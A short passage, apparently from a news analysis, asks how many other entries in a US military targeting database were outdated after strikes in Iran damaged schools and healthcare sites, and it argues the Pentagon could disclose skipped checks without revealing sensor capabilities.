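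The most important unanswered question is how many other entries in the database were equally old. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Airwars records that Admiral Cooper said his command's assessment had found no link to US munitions in any of the 38 cases other than Minab. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check this without the evidence.

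Some of this is rightly secret, because images can reveal what sensors are able to detect. The Pentagon could still say which checks it had skipped, how many other records it had since found to be out of date, and whether it had struck any of those sites. Iran would learn little about American sensors from the answers.
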